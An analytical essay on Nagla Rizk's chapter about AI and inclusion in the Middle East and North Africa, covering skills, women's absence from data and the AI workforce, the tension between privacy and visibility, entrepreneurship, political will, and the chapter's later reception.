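The chapter's argument about skills goes beyond retraining workers whose jobs machines might take. Countries also need people who can build AI systems, check them and notice when they are wrong. If only a few people can do this, the employers who pay most will hire them, and small firms and public services will have to rely on imported systems that nobody nearby can properly examine. Rizk said on the Instant Coffee podcast that AI companies in Egypt told her center's researchers how hard it was to keep staff.

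Rizk recommends "cross-skilling", which means teaching some technology to people in other fields and teaching technologists about those fields. This makes sense given the mistakes described above, because a programmer might see nothing wrong with the 10 percent figure for the invented province, while someone who had worked on labor surveys would ask where the offline households were.

### Women and AI

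Since the chapter came out, Rizk has applied its argument about data most fully to women. She leads the regional hub of the Feminist AI Research Network, which supports AI projects meant to correct inequalities, particularly between men and women. In a profile for the A+ Alliance, she says women are missing both from the data and from the people who make algorithms. Carver (2026), in *Redesigning the Algorithm*, reports her warning that policy will overlook women if the data leave them out.

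Rizk attributes the shortage of women making AI more to jobs than to schooling. The region's gap between men and women is much wider in scientific and technical work than in education for those fields. Educating more women would therefore solve only part of the problem unless employers also hired them.

The hub has supported work on Arabic data sets used to test language systems for bias. It has also backed an AI tutoring system for community schools in Upper Egypt, where one teacher may have girls of several ages in one classroom. The system helps the teacher give each girl suitable mathematics lessons in Arabic.

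Rizk's best regional example of a biased algorithm comes from ride-hailing. The apps pay bonuses to drivers who work long hours, and women with children or relatives to look after tend to work fewer. Some make up for it by driving at odd hours, including in remote areas with poor phone coverage, which puts them at risk. The unfairness comes from what the company chose to reward rather than from data blindness, since the app records exactly how many hours each woman drove. More complete data would help only if someone used them to argue for a different rule.

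### Would better data mean more surveillance?

Collecting more data about people who are invisible to the state could help them, but it could also remove the protection that some of them get from being missing from its data. A government that can find a street vendor to pay her can also find her to tax her, fine her or question her about a protest. Rizk says governments in the region have neglected civil liberties, so these people may be wise to stay invisible.

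Rizk and Schonwetter point out that some MENA governments introduced digital identity programs and biometric passports before they had effective privacy laws, that security agencies hold personal data, and that facial recognition can be used for political surveillance. They want governments to open up data without breaching privacy, and consider a data protection law the minimum. In *Covid-19 and the need for new approaches to capture informality in Egypt* (Business Forward, 2020), Rizk also calls for sharing anonymized data, breaking up data monopolies and involving the communities concerned.

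These are sensible safeguards, but anonymity conflicts with her remedy for data blur. The more finely a statistics office breaks down its figures, the easier it becomes to recognize someone. A table of informal workers by district, sex, age and marital status may have a cell with only one divorced woman. Egypt's open data policy mentions differential privacy, a method that adds small random changes to published figures to hide whether any particular person was counted. Masaar objects that the policy doesn't require agencies to use it. Requiring it would still leave a problem, because the groups Rizk worries about are often small. A random change of five people hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of eight nearly useless.

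Rizk's answer works better for statistics than for relief payments. A planner counting the unemployed in a district doesn't need their names, and independent researchers could do the counting, but a government sending 500 pounds to a particular woman has to know who she is. Rizk relies on laws to restrain the state in such cases, and the state itself would have to enforce them.

Rizk's center works with women who sell goods informally through Facebook and WhatsApp and who fear that the authorities will tax them once they become visible. The center is trying to secure tax breaks to give them a reason to come forward. Whether they should accept depends on how much they trust the government to keep the tax breaks in place once it has their names.

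## What does Rizk recommend, and how has the chapter been used?

In her Toronto abstract, Rizk proposes youth entrepreneurship, skills, an enabling environment and political will as remedies. These depend on one another. For example, a programmer in Cairo with a good idea for an app still needs data to build it, money for servers and customers who can get online.

### Young entrepreneurs

One argument for entrepreneurship is that graduate jobs are scarce, and some educated young people who can't find one can create their own work and perhaps hire others. Local founders also know things about daily life that a foreign company may miss. In her conversation with Shah, Rizk gives several Egyptian examples. Hudhud is an Arabic app that monitors the weather and advises farmers on their crops through a chatbot. MerQ makes virtual assistants for banking and other services, and the Applied Innovation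 Center is working on a system to diagnose vision disorders.

The clearest examples of local knowledge proving useful are in transport. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021), a report that Rizk co-wrote, describes two services that started in Egypt in 2017. Halan let people order rides in tuk-tuks, the three-wheeled taxis common in poorer districts, and Swvl let them book seats on buses by phone. Both built on the informal transport that many Egyptians already used.

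But profitable local ideas soon attract larger companies. Uber later introduced bus services, though Swvl kept growing and expanded abroad. Uber also bought Careem, its smaller regional competitor, which the handbook's index lists on page 647, in a more hopeful part of the chapter. Such a sale can make founders rich and encourage others to try, but it leaves riders and drivers with one fewer company to choose from.

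A successful startup may do little for the people who work through it. On the Instant Coffee podcast, Rizk says that platform drivers typically aren't employees, so they get no social or health insurance. She still values the work, because it gives people a living in a harsh economy. Her center is trying to include these workers in Egypt's labor market survey, and it works with them, policymakers and the platforms' chief executives to improve conditions. Rizk also led the Egyptian team of Fairwork, a project that rates platforms on how they treat workers. A poor rating may embarrass a company into changing without a new law, but a company with no serious competitor can probably ignore it.

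Entrepreneurship can also be driven from the top down. Shah lived between Jeddah and Mecca from 2017 to 2019 and saw the Saudi state promote tech entrepreneurship through polished startup competitions and hackathons, as part of its plans for an economy after oil. Startups at Mecca's university used cameras and AI to spot dangerous crowding among pilgrims. This could save lives, but Shah says such projects rely heavily on traditional pilgrim guides while diminishing their work. A government can therefore support plenty of startups without including many more people.

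The index also lists 100 Million Healthy Lives, an Egyptian public health campaign, on page 646. A campaign like this would probably interest Rizk because a clinic that tests anyone who walks in will record street vendors and domestic workers who are missing from payroll data. It will also collect sensitive information about them.

### Are skills or opportunities the bigger problem?

Rizk told the podcast that the most important thing to invest in "is not the technology, it's the people." She accepts that people who lose their jobs need a safety net, but would rather help them develop the skills to earn a living or start a business. A safety net may also help people start businesses, since a parent with no savings can't easily risk a year on a startup that will probably fail.

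Wright instead emphasizes the lack of chances to use skills at work. Wright doesn't see more investment as a panacea either, and calls for an environment in which people can innovate.

Suppose a town has 100 graduates and 60 jobs that suit them. A good course for all 100 may change who gets the jobs, but 40 people will still go without unless employers create more. If five of those 40 start businesses that survive, and each hires three of the others, 20 people will have work. If founders can't get data, loans or affordable computing, perhaps only one business will survive and only four people will have work, even though the course was the same. This assumes that the new businesses don't take customers from existing ones, which would make the gain smaller.

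Rizk could accept all of this. When Shah's interviewer asked her in 2024 what was holding AI back in Egypt, she mentioned the environment for entrepreneurs first and then training. She differs from Wright mainly on what a government should do first, and the answer probably varies by country. Wright also warns against treating the region as a single entity, because countries such as Tunisia, Jordan and Egypt are at different stages in making laws on AI and data.

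Rizk blames the gap between women's scientific education and their employment more on jobs than on schooling, and the gap supports Wright's emphasis. Dihal and colleagues report that women make up 70 percent of university science students in Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates but hold only 12 percent of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics there. Part of the difference may be a delay, since many people now in these jobs graduated when fewer women studied science, but only a very long delay could explain all of it.

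Emigration is also a problem for any plan that starts with training. If Egypt trains an engineer who then moves to Dubai, Egypt has paid for a skill that a richer country uses. The engineer may send money home, but a startup in Cairo still can't hire them. Rizk recommends that countries with many skilled people and countries with money work together rather than compete. She would like rich countries to lead a regional increase in AI investment, and all countries in the region to make their data laws more alike, as Europe has done. A small firm in Tunis could then sell to customers in Riyadh without learning a new set of rules.

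The Economic Research Forum similarly calls for national reforms and regional cooperation. It's less clear why the Gulf states would agree, because they can already attract engineers from their neighbors with higher pay. They might have more reason to cooperate if their companies could open offices in Cairo or Tunis and hire people there at lower wages. Rizk calls the will to collaborate the region's biggest challenge and says it "remains to be seen" how realistic the idea is.

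### Who would have to act?

Most of Rizk's remedies require governments to act. Ministries would have to release data, parliaments to pass laws that small firms can afford to follow, and regulators to stop large companies from shutting out new ones. Rizk also wants training and education in Egypt to involve more private organizations, and she says the country needs legislation to coordinate the work of agencies.

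Governments could also influence which kinds of AI people use. On the podcast, Rizk distinguishes technology that helps people work from technology that replaces them, and wants the region to encourage the first kind, for example in medicine and farming. Hudhud seems to fit, since it advises farmers rather than replacing them. Self-driving taxis replace drivers, and at the Cairo workshop behind the report by Dihal and colleagues, the anthropologist Yasmine Moataz described the threat they pose to immigrant drivers in Dubai.

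Many tools are harder to classify. Suppose a program lets a clerk answer twice as many letters a day. An office with a long backlog can use it to answer people sooner, while an office with no backlog can get rid of half its clerks. The same program can have either effect, so a government can't just approve helpful programs and reject harmful ones. It has more control over what it buys itself. For instance, a health ministry could put diagnostic software in rural clinics that have no specialist to replace.

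Rizk says all this needs political will, but that phrase can easily become circular. If people judge whether a ministry had the will only by whether it opened its data, they can't use political will to explain the decision or work out how to change it.

Rizk's remark that political will exists mostly for large businesses that cooperate with the government is more useful, because it raises the question of what officials get in return. A large company can offer an investment for a minister to announce, and it may also hold data that security agencies want. Dihal and colleagues mention disputes in Egypt over the state's access to ride-hailing data for national security. Small businesses have little comparable to offer unless they organize.

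If this explanation is right, governments should be quickest to adopt remedies that do little to weaken powerful companies and agencies. Training is one such remedy, and Dihal and colleagues report that governments across the region have made it a priority. The Emirates, for example, have an Advanced Skills Strategy. Governments should be slower to adopt open data and strict competition rules, which take an advantage away from whoever holds the data or dominates the market. Egypt's 2025 open data policy is a partial exception, despite its gaps. This pattern supports the explanation only weakly, since training is also popular and relatively easy to organize.

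Rizk expects change to come gradually, as entrepreneurs, civil society groups, researchers and artists, together with "some champions in policy making," push for small wins. This seems realistic for a region where governments restrict organized opposition. A sympathetic official may well get useful figures published. But the next official can take them down, so small wins last only if they become law or enough people come to depend on them.

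### How have others used the chapter?

Wright's summary appeared on 23 June 2021, about a year after the handbook. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, where Wright was partnerships manager, then reprinted it that year in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)*. The reprint probably brought the chapter more readers but added no new assessment of it.

C4E Journal's companion bibliography lists 32 works under the chapter, seven of them starred as Rizk's own further readings. The list is a reading guide and doesn't record the chapter's influence, and 22 of the works came out before 2020. Two later entries bear on Rizk's recommendations. According to the journal's summaries, Heath (2021) found that the Emirates' AI strategy doesn't explicitly mention including women, and that very few women sit on the country's AI council. Youssef (2021) found that greater use of digital technology in Tunisia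 had widened the digital divide, because some people lack stable internet access or the skills to use online services. Both findings fit Rizk's warning about investing in technology alone, but neither summary indicates that the research drew on the chapter.

The bibliography also includes the report by Dihal and colleagues, published by the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It covers the stories people in the region tell about intelligent machines, from medieval automata to science fiction. The report isn't independent evidence of the chapter's influence, because Rizk is one of its five authors and her center was the partner for the October 2019 workshop that led to it.

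The report cites the chapter five times:

- for the point that differences between countries affect how people there see new technology;
- as further reading on how big data and algorithms can reflect existing biases and make them worse;
- for the phrase "rays of hope," which describes startups that give educated young people work;
- for high unemployment among the young and the educated;
- for the "threat of de-contextualization and technological determinism."

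In the last and most substantial citation, Dihal and colleagues use the chapter to criticize Egypt's earlier investment in information technology, which they say followed "one size fits all" policies that served large, often foreign, companies and made little effort to meet local needs or reduce inequality. De-contextualization here means copying a policy or technology without adapting it to the place. They ask whether the region's new AI strategies will repeat the mistake, and answer that the effect on inclusion "is yet to be tested."

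Rizk also co-wrote a 2024 work on data governance with Schonwetter, which quotes the chapter and uses its idea of data myopia. An independent 2026 study of workers' exposure to AI, by AlAzzawi and Hlasny, cites the chapter but doesn't take its measurements from it. These works are too few to show how widely scholars have taken up the chapter. Apart from Wright's summary, the ones that use its concepts most fully are those Rizk co-wrote.

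### Rizk's policy roles

Rizk's work on Egypt's AI strategy and for its National Council for AI has given her more direct ways to influence policy than a handbook chapter. According to the biography in the INDL-MEA-1 Conference's *Keynote speakers*, she also leads the MENA AI Observatory, which her center set up to connect researchers, startups, civil society groups and students working on responsible AI, and to collect research in Arabic and English.

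Egypt's 2021 strategy came a year after the chapter and could have drawn on it, but similar recommendations were already common. The chapter's further readings include a 2018 World Bank report that urged the region to encourage innovation and entrepreneurship among its educated youth, and a 2017 World Economic Forum report that called for investment in education. Any ideas the strategy shares with the chapter could have come from those reports, from Rizk in person or from other contributors. In March 2024, while on the council's secretariat, Rizk still saw the problem she describes in the chapter, an imbalance between the government's use of AI and the development of private businesses, especially small ones.

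Rizk has since worked on policy for the wider region too. *AI Futures Arab Region*, by Kenney, Awad and colleagues, lists her as an author. The report's core team came from the United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia, and its partners included the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, and the American University of Beirut. Rizk's involvement shows that these organizations wanted her expertise, but it doesn't show that the chapter was the reason or that the chapter led any government to change its plans.
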